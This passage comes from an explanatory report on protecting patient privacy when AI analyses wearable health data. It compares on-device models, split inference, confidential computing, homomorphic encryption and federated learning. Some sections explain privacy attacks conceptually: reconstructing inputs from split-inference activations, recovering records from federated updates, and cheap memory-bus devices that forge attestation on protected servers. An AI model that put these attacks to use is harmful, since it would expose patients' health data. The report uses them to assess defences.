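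A maker that kept only the gaps also could not check later for structural heart disease, which the 2026 model detects from ten seconds of the raw trace. Data minimisation is meant to stop companies from finding new uses for old data, but some of those uses would help patients.

Recording fewer signals in the first place reduces model performance more. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) reports that average AUC fell by between 14.5 and 34.9 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model, when existing hospital models received lead I alone instead of all 12 leads. A model trained on lead I from the start would probably lose less.

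Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Inertia-1*, trained more than 1,000 models on readings from wearable motion sensors. When they cut the rate from 20 readings a second to one, the models were about as good at recognising activities such as walking, but worse at predicting disease. Combining the three directions of movement into one overall strength made the models worse at every kind of task. Large health studies often release only that single number, partly to protect participants' privacy, so this protection makes the data less useful for research.

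### Fewer record fields and shorter histories

An app can also ask for fewer facts about its user. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a Google model trained on wearable data from 5 million people. Adding demographic facts about the person improved 22 of 30 health predictions, but only modestly, and the largest version of the model gained the least.

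The researchers suggest that the large model had already learned to infer demographic traits from the sensor data. If so, an app could stop asking about them without losing much accuracy, but its users would gain little privacy.

The same tests show that sensor data may be unnecessary for some predictions. On 6 of the 30 predictions, SensorFM did not beat a simple model that used only the demographic facts. Those facts did well at predicting some heart-risk scores, which doctors calculate partly from the same facts, so it's not surprising that wristband data added little.

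Few studies measure what a company loses by deleting recordings sooner. The closest evidence is *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (Soyebo, Donawa and colleagues, 2026). The study gave small language models between one day and one month of a person's data to estimate that day's stress on a scale of 1 to 5. Longer histories made little difference. The lowest average error, 0.43 points, came from a single day of sensor data, compared with 0.51 for the same model with a month.

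Replacing a month of daily readings with their average, spread, lowest and highest values improved the models' performance and cut the input from 1,161 tokens to 461. The study covered only 16 people, and an error of half a point may be easy to achieve if most people report a middling score on most days.

Some analyses need old data. In the ECG-matching study, how much a person's ECG had changed helped predict deaths. Measuring that change requires an earlier recording, but the wearer's phone could store it.

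### Why developers want more data

Developers train a foundation model on a large amount of unlabelled data and then adapt it to many tasks. *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024) reports that such a model improved steadily up to about 100,000 hours of wearable data, then more slowly, especially around 10 million hours.

Narayanswamy and colleagues have since trained on 2 billion hours of recordings. The gains continued at a nearly constant pace as long as the model grew along with the data. Their model, SensorFM, beat models built on hand-designed measurements in 34 of 35 tasks. These results give companies a reason to keep every recording they can.

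This evidence has two limits. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) points out that earlier demonstrations mostly used the same hardware worn in the same place, so the pattern may not hold across the mix of devices people use. Xu and colleagues found that making a model ten times larger without adding data brought almost no improvement, but that more people and more recordings per person helped it predict disease.

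A detector for one condition needs much less data than a model for all kinds of health prediction. In *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, Mishra, Adam and colleagues (2026) trained an atrial fibrillation detector with 14 million parameters on 67,432 ECGs, then tested it unchanged on more than 1.25 million recordings from six other sources. A company that tells customers it checks their heart rhythm would struggle to argue that it needs recordings from millions of them. The argument is easier if the company says it is building a model for all kinds of health prediction. Companies can therefore expand what counts as "necessary" by describing a broader purpose, and regulators that accept vague purposes greatly weaken the data minimization principle.

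The better argument for more data is that a small sample may include too few patients with rare conditions for a model to learn from. SCL's *Data minimisation, privacy and AI* says organisations must balance minimisation against other aims, such as building accurate models that don't discriminate. The UK regulator's guidance suggests adding data about under-represented groups or removing data about over-represented ones, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO launches guidance on AI and data protection*.

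Removing surplus data fits data minimisation better than adding more data. The maker could discard most of its normal recordings and keep the unusual ones. But people with unusual records are also the easiest to identify in a membership inference attack, so the patients whose records are most needed for training also need the most protection.

### Running the model on the phone

With on-device inference, the maker sends the trained model to the phone, and the phone analyses the recording, so the raw data need not leave the device. The model has to fit into the phone's memory, run fast enough and leave some battery for other uses.

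The usual way to shrink a model is quantisation, which rounds its parameters so that each takes fewer bits. Developers often store a parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with 3 billion parameters takes 6 gigabytes (GB). Four bits can represent only 16 values. If the parameters in one block run from −0.8 to 0.7, the software can space these values 0.1 apart and store 0.234 as 0.2. At half a byte each, 3 billion parameters take 1.5 GB, plus a little extra to record the spacing for each block.

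Rounding usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The research on edited language models showed that it can also undo an attempt to remove information from a model, so a maker that removes a patient's data this way should test the rounded version too.

Rhythm detectors barely need the technique, since the one Mishra and colleagues trained would take about 56 MB at 4 bytes per parameter. Some analysis doesn't need a phone. *On-device Computation of Single-lead ECG Parameters for Real-time Remote Cardiac Health Assessment* (2025) describes a method that measures the intervals within each heartbeat on a low-power chip in the device, with results comparable to those of a standard 12-lead machine for two heart conditions. The method depends on a clean signal because a single-lead device has no other lead to check against.

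Language models need far more computing resources. In *HealthSLM-Bench*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2025) ran three of them on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, all stored at 4-bit precision. The table compares these models' times with those reported by Soyebo and colleagues, who used iPhones and iPads, and in *RETRACE* (2026), which describes a small model that estimates opioid cravings from wearable signals.

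| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Time for one result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETRACE | Not a language model | Apple M4 chip | Under a millisecond | *RETRACE* |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | iPhone or iPad | 0.4 to 0.5 seconds | Soyebo and colleagues |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | iPhone 15 Pro Max | 1.8 seconds | Wang and colleagues |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | iPhone 15 Pro Max | 7.6 seconds | Wang and colleagues |
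| Llama 2 | 7 billion | iPhone 15 Pro Max | 57 seconds | Wang and colleagues |

Memory is the tighter limit. Wang and colleagues recorded 6.5 GB in use when running Phi-3-mini on a phone with 8 GB, which left little to spare. The model's parameters account for only about 1.9 GB, so the total probably includes the phone's other software.

Battery life limits computing more on the wearable than on the phone. In *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable*, Tussa, Heredia and Roy (2025) describe building a 30-gram device that hooks over the ear and answers spoken questions about what the wearer sees. To last a day on its 200 milliamp-hour battery, the device could draw only about 8 milliamps on average, but listening for its wake phrase alone drew 80 to 100, which emptied the battery in about two hours. They therefore designed it for short sessions and left the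 heavy computing to the paired phone. An iPhone 14 answered typical questions in two to three seconds without using the cloud.

Sending data also drains the battery. In the same device, recording sound drew 50 to 60 milliamps, and switching on the radio raised the current to between 80 and 100 milliamps. A band that analysed its own readings and sent only the resulting label could keep its radio off for most of the day.

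Some products already analyze data on the device. Apple's ECG app, released in 2018, classifies each 30-second recording on the watch. Apple has also built a language model with about 3 billion parameters into its recent phones, and since 2025 other companies' apps have been able to use it without sending the user's text to a server. For many other products, including Google's irregular-rhythm feature, customers cannot easily find out where the analysis happens. If a result still appears when the phone is in flight mode, the phone can do the analysis itself, although the app may upload the recording later.

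### How small models compare with cloud models

A phone can run a full-sized detector for a fixed task such as labelling a heart rhythm, so patients do not have to give up accuracy to keep their data private. It is still unclear whether a model on the phone can also replace the large language models that interpret health data in conversation.

Wang and colleagues compared nine small models with 12 larger ones, including GPT-4, on eight tasks, including estimating fatigue, stress and calories burned from wearable data. Without extra training, the small models had a slightly lower average error on stress (0.61 against 0.64) and higher average accuracy on fatigue (52% against 42%). Their average error on calories was about three times as large.

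Those averages make the small models look better by comparison, because some of the larger ones were very weak. One scored zero on fatigue. GPT-4 got 72% right, and the best small model got 64%. Nearly all the models did badly at distinguishing six levels of physical activity. The small models averaged 16% and the large ones 20%, when guessing would give about 17%. After extra training, some small models gave the most common answer every time, and balancing the training data did not improve their results. A model like that is useless for a patient whose condition is uncommon. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and cloud models have improved a great deal since.

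In *HiMe*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a health assistant that people can run on their own hardware and tested it with 22 newer models on data from 50 people. In one test, the assistant had to answer a question about someone's readings, usually to within 2% of the correct number, and show that it had looked the number up.

| Model | Where it runs | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
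| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google's cloud | 94% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | User's hardware | 91% |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI's cloud | 76% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | User's hardware | 47% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | User's hardware | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | User's hardware | 0% |

In 47% of its answers, the smallest model also stated numbers it had not looked up. The 27-billion-parameter model nearly matched the best cloud model, but it would need about 13.5 GB of memory at 4 bits, more than the 8 GB phone that Wang and colleagues used has. Liu and colleagues timed it on an H200, a data-centre chip. Running it locally would therefore take a powerful computer at home or in a clinic. The cloud models tested were their makers' lighter versions, so the gap between the local models and the strongest cloud models is probably wider.

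None of the models was reliable over a longer exchange. In a five-question conversation, the best local model got every step right 44% of the time and Gemini 37%, and most models never did.

Liu and colleagues also found a way to run a large model less often. The assistant writes a simple rule, such as a heart rate limit, and the model runs only when a reading crosses the limit. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this caught 89% of the unusual events that the researchers had inserted, compared with 69% when the model checked on a fixed schedule, and it used 76 times fewer tokens. With a 26-billion-parameter model, the rule caught fewer events than the fixed schedule did, 43% compared with 57%. An app that used a cloud model could run the rule on the phone and send only the readings around an alert.

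Few studies have directly compared phone and cloud processing on the same patients. Sparrock and colleagues plan to use both in their smoking study, which had enrolled 37 of its 90 patients by January 2026. They expect to publish in 2027.

### What stays exposed when the model runs locally

On-device inference keeps the recording off the server during analysis, but the result often leaves the phone anyway. If the app syncs "possible atrial fibrillation" to an online account to show it on the wearer's tablet, the app's maker receives the diagnosis even without the ECG. The assistant that Liu and colleagues built can reply through WeChat or Telegram, which sends its conclusions through those companies' systems even though the analysis took place at home.

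Usage logs can reveal the same thing. An app that reports which screens people open might record that someone viewed the page on atrial fibrillation after an alert. As in the Flo case, an advertising kit could pass on that event, however the app handles the recording.

Backups copy an app's files to the phone maker's cloud unless the developer or the user excludes them. The phone maker can read the copy if it holds the encryption key.

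Anyone who can unlock a lost or seized phone can read the data on it. If the phone holds the only copy, a wearer who loses it also loses their history. The maker could offer a backup that only the wearer can decrypt, but then nobody could restore it for a wearer who forgets the password.

Running a model on the device protects the user's data but can weaken privacy for the patients whose data trained the model. A cloud provider can keep the parameters secret and show users only the answers. An app that stores the model on users' phones exposes the parameters to anyone who can extract them. Attackers with the parameters can mount stronger membership attacks than they could with the answers alone. Makers should therefore test a model against such attacks before shipping it, or train it with differential privacy.

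If no recordings come back, the maker may also not notice that the detector fails on a new watch or for people with a particular condition. It could ask some wearers to share the strips that a doctor has corrected, which would need far less data than collecting every recording.

### Splitting a model between phone and cloud

When a model is too big for the phone, the phone can run the first few layers and send the resulting numbers, called intermediate values or activations, to a server that runs the rest. Developers call this split inference. The server never receives the recording or the text, which can sound like strong protection.

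The server can often reconstruct a patient's readings from what the phone sends. Suppose the model layer on the phone takes two readings, 7 and 3, and sends their sum and difference, 10 and 4. Anyone who knows the rule can recover both readings. If the phone sent only the sum, the server could not tell 7 and 3 from 6 and 4. Real layers fall between these two cases, and the server usually knows the rule because the company that owns it also supplied the model.

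*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) sets out the standard attack on images as a search for the input x that makes this sum as small as possible:

d(f(x), h) + λR(x)

Here f is the layers on the phone, h is the values the server received, and d is the distance between the output of f and h. R penalizes inputs that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. The attacker starts with a random image, runs it through a copy of the phone's layers, compares the output with h and adjusts the image, repeating these steps until the output nearly matches h. Such attacks can rebuild private details of a picture pixel by pixel.

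Text is vulnerable too. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes an attack by a server that follows the rules and uses only the values it would normally receive. Trying every possible sentence would take too long, so the attack adjusts the numbers that represent the words until the phone's layers produce the values the server received. The paper calls the method remarkably effective. It also cites a proof that different texts almost always produce different values inside a language model, so in principle the values still contain the whole message.

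Running more layers on the phone makes the attack harder, according to earlier work reviewed in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026). But the phone then has to do more of the computation that splitting was meant to move to the cloud. Another defence is to add random noise to the values before sending them. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) describes this as practical and widely used, but says it inevitably makes the model less accurate.

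These attacks recovered images and text, so they do not show how well a server could rebuild a heart trace. The server might not need to rebuild it, because the values are already linked to a customer's account and a model could look for disease in them directly. For the same reason, the GDPR would treat the values as health data.

A rhythm detector fits on a phone, so the wristband's maker does not need to split it between the phone and a server. There is more reason to split a language model that reads someone's full medical history, but with such a model the server could recover the user's words from the data the phone sends. If the model is too large for the phone, it can instead run on cloud hardware designed to keep the operator from reading the data.

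## Can the cloud use patient data without being able to read it?

An ordinary cloud server has to decrypt a recording before a model can analyse it, so whoever controls the server can read it. Three techniques are meant to prevent this. Confidential computing processes data inside hardware designed to keep the server's operator out. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers that stay encrypted. Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the records in one place.

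### A locked area inside the processor

A cloud computer usually runs several customers' programs at once, and software called a hypervisor keeps them apart. Normally the hypervisor can read every customer's memory. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip and blocks the hypervisor from reading or changing it. The protected area is called an enclave, or a confidential virtual machine if it holds a whole operating system.

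Encryption doesn't tell a phone which program is running in the protected area, and a dishonest host could start one that copies every recording. Remote attestation deals with this by proving which software is running. For the wristband, it would work like this:

1. When the protected area starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software in it. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint.
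2. The software creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and passes the public one to the processor.
3. The processor puts the fingerprint and the public key in a report, and signs the report with a key unique to that chip.
4. The phone checks that the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature and that the fingerprint matches software the phone trusts.
5. The phone encrypts the recording with the public key, so only the software holding the private key can open it.
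6. The software runs the rhythm model, encrypts the result for the phone and deletes the recording.

Attestation identifies the software that is running but does not show whether it protects patients' privacy. If the app maker's program copies each diagnosis into the maker's customer database, the attestation report will still confirm that this program is running. Confidential computing therefore hides data from the cloud host, but it hides data from the app's maker only if the program keeps no copy and outsiders can check that.

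Confidential computing seems to cause little slowdown. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, say that Google's confidential graphics processors have "minimal performance impact", but they work for Google, which sells the service, and they give no figure. Ordinary processors are more limiting. In conference slides, Google (2026) describes private analytics that run only on ordinary processors, using a 4-billion-parameter model, and names speed and memory as obstacles to using models above 20 billion parameters.

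### Apple's and Google's private clouds

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a large model needs unencrypted access to a request, so Apple could not use the end-to-end encryption that protects its messages. Instead, the phone sends data only to servers whose software fingerprints appear in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Apple publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. The servers delete each request after replying and have no remote login for administrators.

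Apple also makes it hard to single out one person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. Each phone encrypts its request so that only some of the servers can decrypt it, so someone who took over one server would see only a small, arbitrary share of requests.

The promise to keep nothing applies only to inference. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security firm, points out that a system used for training would have to retain something from the data. A health app that advertises private processing should therefore say whether that includes training.

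Publishing the software has helped outsiders find flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company, working in a test environment Apple provides, found a weakness in server setup code. An attacker could use it to write files with full privileges and redirect the server's operating data to another machine. Apple awarded the researcher $150,000.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still controls the software, and a ledger lists every Google machine in the system. The most sensitive components must pass checks based on security hardware from at least two independent suppliers. Apple has since added a pop-up for AI features that send data to Google Cloud, as Christoffel (2026) reports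 in *Apple adds new popup for AI features*. Other companies' apps can also use the system. The meeting assistant Hedy AI began offering it as an option in September, according to Scott (2026) in *Hedy AI Brings Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) Private Cloud Compute To Its Meeting Assistant*. A small health app could presumably do the same without building its own private cloud.

Google launched its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that combines AMD processors with encrypted memory, Google's own AI chips, and a relay that hides users' IP addresses. At launch, an internal Google service checked each server and gave approved ones a secret key, and the phone checked only that the server had the key.

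Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the design. The review took 100 person-days and did not cover the underlying AMD technology. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue employee. They say that Google could still expose the data if it decided to "as a whole organization", and that no practical design could prevent this because Google builds the chips that process the data.

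Both systems originally kept no memory of past requests. In September 2026, Google announced plans for a memory that would let an assistant keep context between sessions, with the keys held only on users' devices (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*). A patient could then discuss a long illness without explaining it again each time, but the stored health information would need lasting protection. Google has also published a tamper-proof record of its server software, so that devices can verify it before sending data.

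### Cheap devices that defeat the hardware

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections cheaply. Server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically each time, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). Anyone watching the encrypted traffic can therefore tell when a value repeats and use the repetitions to work out secrets.

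Two of the 2025 attacks used a small device placed between a server's memory and its main board. The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They took an Intel server that had passed every check and extracted a key that its attestation reports depend on. With the key, they could produce valid-looking reports for programs running with no protection. They also got past the checks for NVIDIA's protected graphics chips.

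This September, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) went further in *DDRop*, with a device built from parts costing $159. It takes minutes to install and makes a server keep using old data as if it were new. An attacker needs physical access only once, to install the device, and can do the rest remotely, including forging attestation reports on Intel machines.

The chipmakers do not plan to fix this on current processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that its technology does not cover physical attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. A fix would require a new encryption circuit in the processor, and *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for one unrealistic as of 2026.

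Some newer attacks don't require physical access to the server. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described a software-only way to extract the secret that one generation of AMD chips uses to derive its signing keys. In July, research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that a connection can pass attestation and still end up at a different, compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none of seven methods of tying the attestation report to the connection prevented this, and that the problem affected the system WhatsApp uses for private AI processing.

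Two more attacks on AMD processors became public in November. *Mior* (2026) corrupts the protection while the server starts, and *SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected program leaves in the processor. In tests, Mior let the host read and change protected memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). AMD issued fixes dated August but planned to give server makers the firmware updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December, so some servers may still be vulnerable.

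### What a patient can still trust

Few people can carry out these attacks, because the attacker needs control of the server's basic software, physical access to the machine, or both, and a criminal with only a clinic's password has neither. The cloud company has both, and so might a technician or a government that orders access to the hardware, which De Meulemeester and colleagues list as a possible route.

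Cloud companies have marketed confidential computing as a way to use the cloud without trusting the provider. The attacks show that patients still have to trust the provider to guard its buildings, install updates and not attack its own customers. This matters most to a European hospital that uses an American provider and worries about US government demands for data, because the hospital wants protection from the provider itself.

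For most patients the technique is still an improvement. It stops an administrator from browsing memory and prevents the accidental logging that exposes data in ordinary systems. If the protection fails, the server is no worse than an ordinary cloud server. However, a maker might use the promise of protection to justify uploading recordings that it could have analysed on the phone.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

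With homomorphic encryption, the phone encrypts the data and keeps the key, the server calculates with the encrypted numbers, and only the phone can read the answer. This method doesn't depend on the server's chip being trustworthy.

The earlier example of a 640-millisecond gap between heartbeats subtracted from an 812-millisecond one can show the principle. Suppose the phone's secret key is 10,007, and it encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of the key:

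- 812 becomes 812 + 53 × 10,007 = 531,183.
- 640 becomes 640 + 38 × 10,007 = 380,906.

The server subtracts one from the other and returns 150,277. The phone divides this by 10,007 and keeps the remainder, 172, which is the right answer. The server never has access to 812, 640 or 172. Multiplication works the same way as long as the true result is smaller than the key.

This toy version is easy to break, because anyone who learns one of the original numbers can subtract it from its encrypted version and find a multiple of the key. Practical schemes also add a small random error, called noise, to each encrypted number. The noise grows with every calculation, fastest in multiplication, and if it grows too large the answer is wrong. In 2009 Craig Gentry showed how to reduce the noise partway through without decrypting the data, a step called bootstrapping. This makes calculations of any length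 possible but takes a lot of computing.

A health app that only adds numbers can avoid that step. *An Agile Homomorphic Encryption and ML-KEM Scheme for Privacy-Preserving Health Data Processing* (2026) tested adding 400 heartbeat intervals, about five minutes' worth. The noise reached about 2^66 and the limit was 2^79, so it could have grown roughly 8,000 times larger before reaching the limit.

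Neural networks are harder to run on encrypted data. They consist mostly of additions and multiplications, but developers have to approximate other steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero, using a formula that contains only those two operations. The encrypted numbers also take up a lot of memory. In *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), shifting values around inside an encrypted block takes more than half the running time.

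### How long encrypted analysis takes

Published timings for heart data cover only simple tasks. *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (2026) reports that encrypting and sending each ECG segment takes less than 50 milliseconds, excluding the server's processing time. The system uses homomorphic encryption to calculate statistics such as the average, with 99.17% agreement with the unencrypted results. The paper lists the computational load of homomorphic encryption as a remaining obstacle.

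*Privacy-Preserving Edge Computing from Pairing-Based Inner Product Functional Encryption* (2025) uses a related method, in which a special key reveals only the result of one calculation. Its simple classifier labels an ECG sample of 188 values as normal or abnormal. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, encryption took 307 milliseconds and decryption took 1,004. A band recording 250 values a second would produce the next 188 in about 750 milliseconds, so the Raspberry Pi would fall behind, though a faster computer might not.

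*Evaluation of Privacy-aware Support Vector Machine (SVM) Learning using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) found that a small classifier ran about 1,000 times slower on encrypted data. At that rate, a rhythm detector that normally takes 10 milliseconds would take 10 seconds, which is tolerable for a wearer who has just recorded a 30-second ECG. A language model that normally answers in 5 seconds would take 83 minutes. The slowdown for a deep network would probably be even greater, since it needs far more multiplications than a small classifier.

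*PRISM* (2025) classified small photographs in 2.42 seconds each with 94.4% accuracy, but each needed only two rounds of encrypted multiplication. *TopoCryptoEEG* (2026) reports that researchers have also classified encrypted brain recordings to detect seizures, depression and dyslexia. Anderson and colleagues say that the best methods fall "many orders of magnitude" short of what modern AI models need. Homomorphic encryption could therefore suit a single-purpose heart test, but not an assistant that reads a whole medical history.

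The server also can't check whether its results are correct. If a fault added 100 to the encrypted difference in the example, the phone would decrypt 272 and could not detect the error. The maker couldn't see which wearers had received warnings unless their phones reported back, so a hospital that wanted to follow up would need the results anyway.

### Training without pooling records

Federated learning trains a model without patient records leaving the hospitals that hold them. A coordinating server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients' records and returns the changed parameters. The server averages them, sends out the new version and repeats the process, often for many rounds. A wristband maker could do the same with customers' phones in place of hospitals.

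The usual method, federated averaging, gives more weight to sites with more patients:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_Kw_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Here w is the shared value of one parameter, K is the number of sites, n₁ is the number of patients at the first site and w₁ is the value that site reached. Suppose three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patients reach values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The shared value is (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.4 + 600 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 440 / 1,000 = 0.44. A plain average would be about 0.37, because it gives the smallest hospital the same weight as the largest.

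### What an update gives away

The returned parameters can reveal the patient records used in training. A simple model might multiply a patient's age and heart rate by one weight each and add a constant. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input times the model's error, and changes the constant in proportion to the error alone. If a hospital trains on a single patient aged 81 with a heart rate of 130, and the scaled error is 0.02, it sends back changes of 1.62, 2.60 and 0.02. The server divides the first two by the third and recovers 81 and 130.

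Training on many patients at once mixes their contributions to a model update, which makes it harder to recover any one patient's data. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han took updates computed from a few examples and rebuilt the original images and text by searching for inputs that would produce the same update. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found in 2021 that such attacks often relied on information a real server might not have, and worked much less well without it. But around the same time, Liam Fowl and colleagues showed that a dishonest server can alter the model it sends out so that the updates contain exact copies of users' data, even from large batches.

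Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Suppose one site has the value 5 and another has 7. They agree on a random number r that the server doesn't know. The first site sends 5 + r and the second sends 7 − r. If r is 83, the server receives 88 and −76. It can't recover 5 or 7 from these, but it can add them to get 12. With three hospitals, each pair shares its own random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. In the example above, the hospitals would hide 20, 120 and 300, and the server would learn only the total of 440.

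If a phone loses its connection, its random numbers no longer cancel and the total is useless. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues published a protocol in 2017 that lets the remaining devices correct the total. The protection is weak in small groups. With two sites, either can subtract its own value from the total and learn the other's. In the three-hospital example, the largest could work out that the other two averaged 0.35.

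Hiding the updates also makes it harder for the server to notice that one hospital has sent faulty or malicious ones. The finished model may still have memorised patient data, so the hospitals would need differential privacy as well.

Some systems combine federated methods with protected hardware. For some of its statistics, Google processes individual users' data inside AMD enclaves and releases only anonymous totals. The protection therefore depends partly on that hardware, which researchers have since attacked.

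### Accuracy against pooled data

*Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* describes a German project that trained software to outline tissue in microscope images at hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig, while each site's data stayed behind its own firewall. The federated model scored 0.754 on a measure of overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect, and a model trained on the pooled data scored 0.719. Averaging across sites may have kept the federated model from fitting one site's quirks too closely, but the project had limited data, and the gap is weak evidence that federated models will beat pooled ones.

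*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* compares the best federated method with pooled and single-site training on four predictions for people with HIV. The figures are AUCs:

| Prediction | Single site | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within one year | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| Death within three years | 0.736 | 0.744 | 0.743 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.831 | 0.844 | 0.848 |
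| Cancer | 0.765 | 0.784 | 0.779 |

Federated training did almost as well as pooling the data here, but pooling improved on a single site by at most 0.017, so there was little to lose. In *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) studied 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. A federated neural network raised the average AUC by 0.06 compared with each hospital's own model, mostly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. For a simpler model, the average gain was only 0.002.

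*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* also reports results comparable to pooled training, at two US centres. *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis*, a study of pancreatic cancer scans, provides less favourable evidence. It reports that the federated method recovered much of the pooled model's performance, but on the Berlin test patients the federated model's balanced accuracy was 0.42, worse than the 0.50 expected from guessing, and the pooled model reached only 0.55. Another federated version scored 0.50 by labelling every patient as having cancer in the lymph nodes.

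### Which technique suits the wristband

The three techniques solve different problems, and a maker could use more than one:

| | Confidential computing | Homomorphic encryption | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Running a model, large or small | Simple calculations and small models | Training a model |
| What it hides | The recording while the server works on it | The recording and the result | The raw recordings |
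| From whom | The host, and the maker if its software keeps no copy | The host and the maker | The maker and the other participants |
| Main weakness | An attacker who controls the server | Nothing proves the server did the right calculation | Updates and the finished model can reveal patients |
| Main cost | Special hardware and some speed | About 1,000 times slower in one small test | Training on every phone or at every hospital |

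The wristband's rhythm check needs none of these techniques, because the phone can run the detector itself. Confidential computing makes sense if the maker adds an assistant that explains a wearer's history and is too large to run on the phone. Federated learning with secure aggregation and differential privacy would let the maker improve its detector without collecting everyone's recordings, although clinicians would still have to label some of them. Homomorphic encryption could serve a narrow purpose, such as averaging heartbeat intervals for a research project that doesn't need individual values.

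### Unwanted uses and harmful results

None of these methods determines which calculations a company may run. A maker could use federated learning to train a model that predicts which wearers will buy a heart drug, then run it on their phones to choose adverts. No recording would leave a phone, and the use might be lawful if the wearers had accepted the terms, but many people would still object. An attestation report would not address their objection, because it would confirm only that the advertising software was the approved version.

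A calculation can be accurate and secret and still produce a harmful result. In the Swedish screening study, about 97% of the heart device's positive results were wrong, and encrypting the recordings would not have corrected them. A correct result can also do harm if an employer requires workers to share it for a wellness programme. None of the techniques stops a thief who logs in with a patient's stolen password.

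The legal duties don't change either. In Europe, for example, the wristband's maker would still need a lawful basis for each use.
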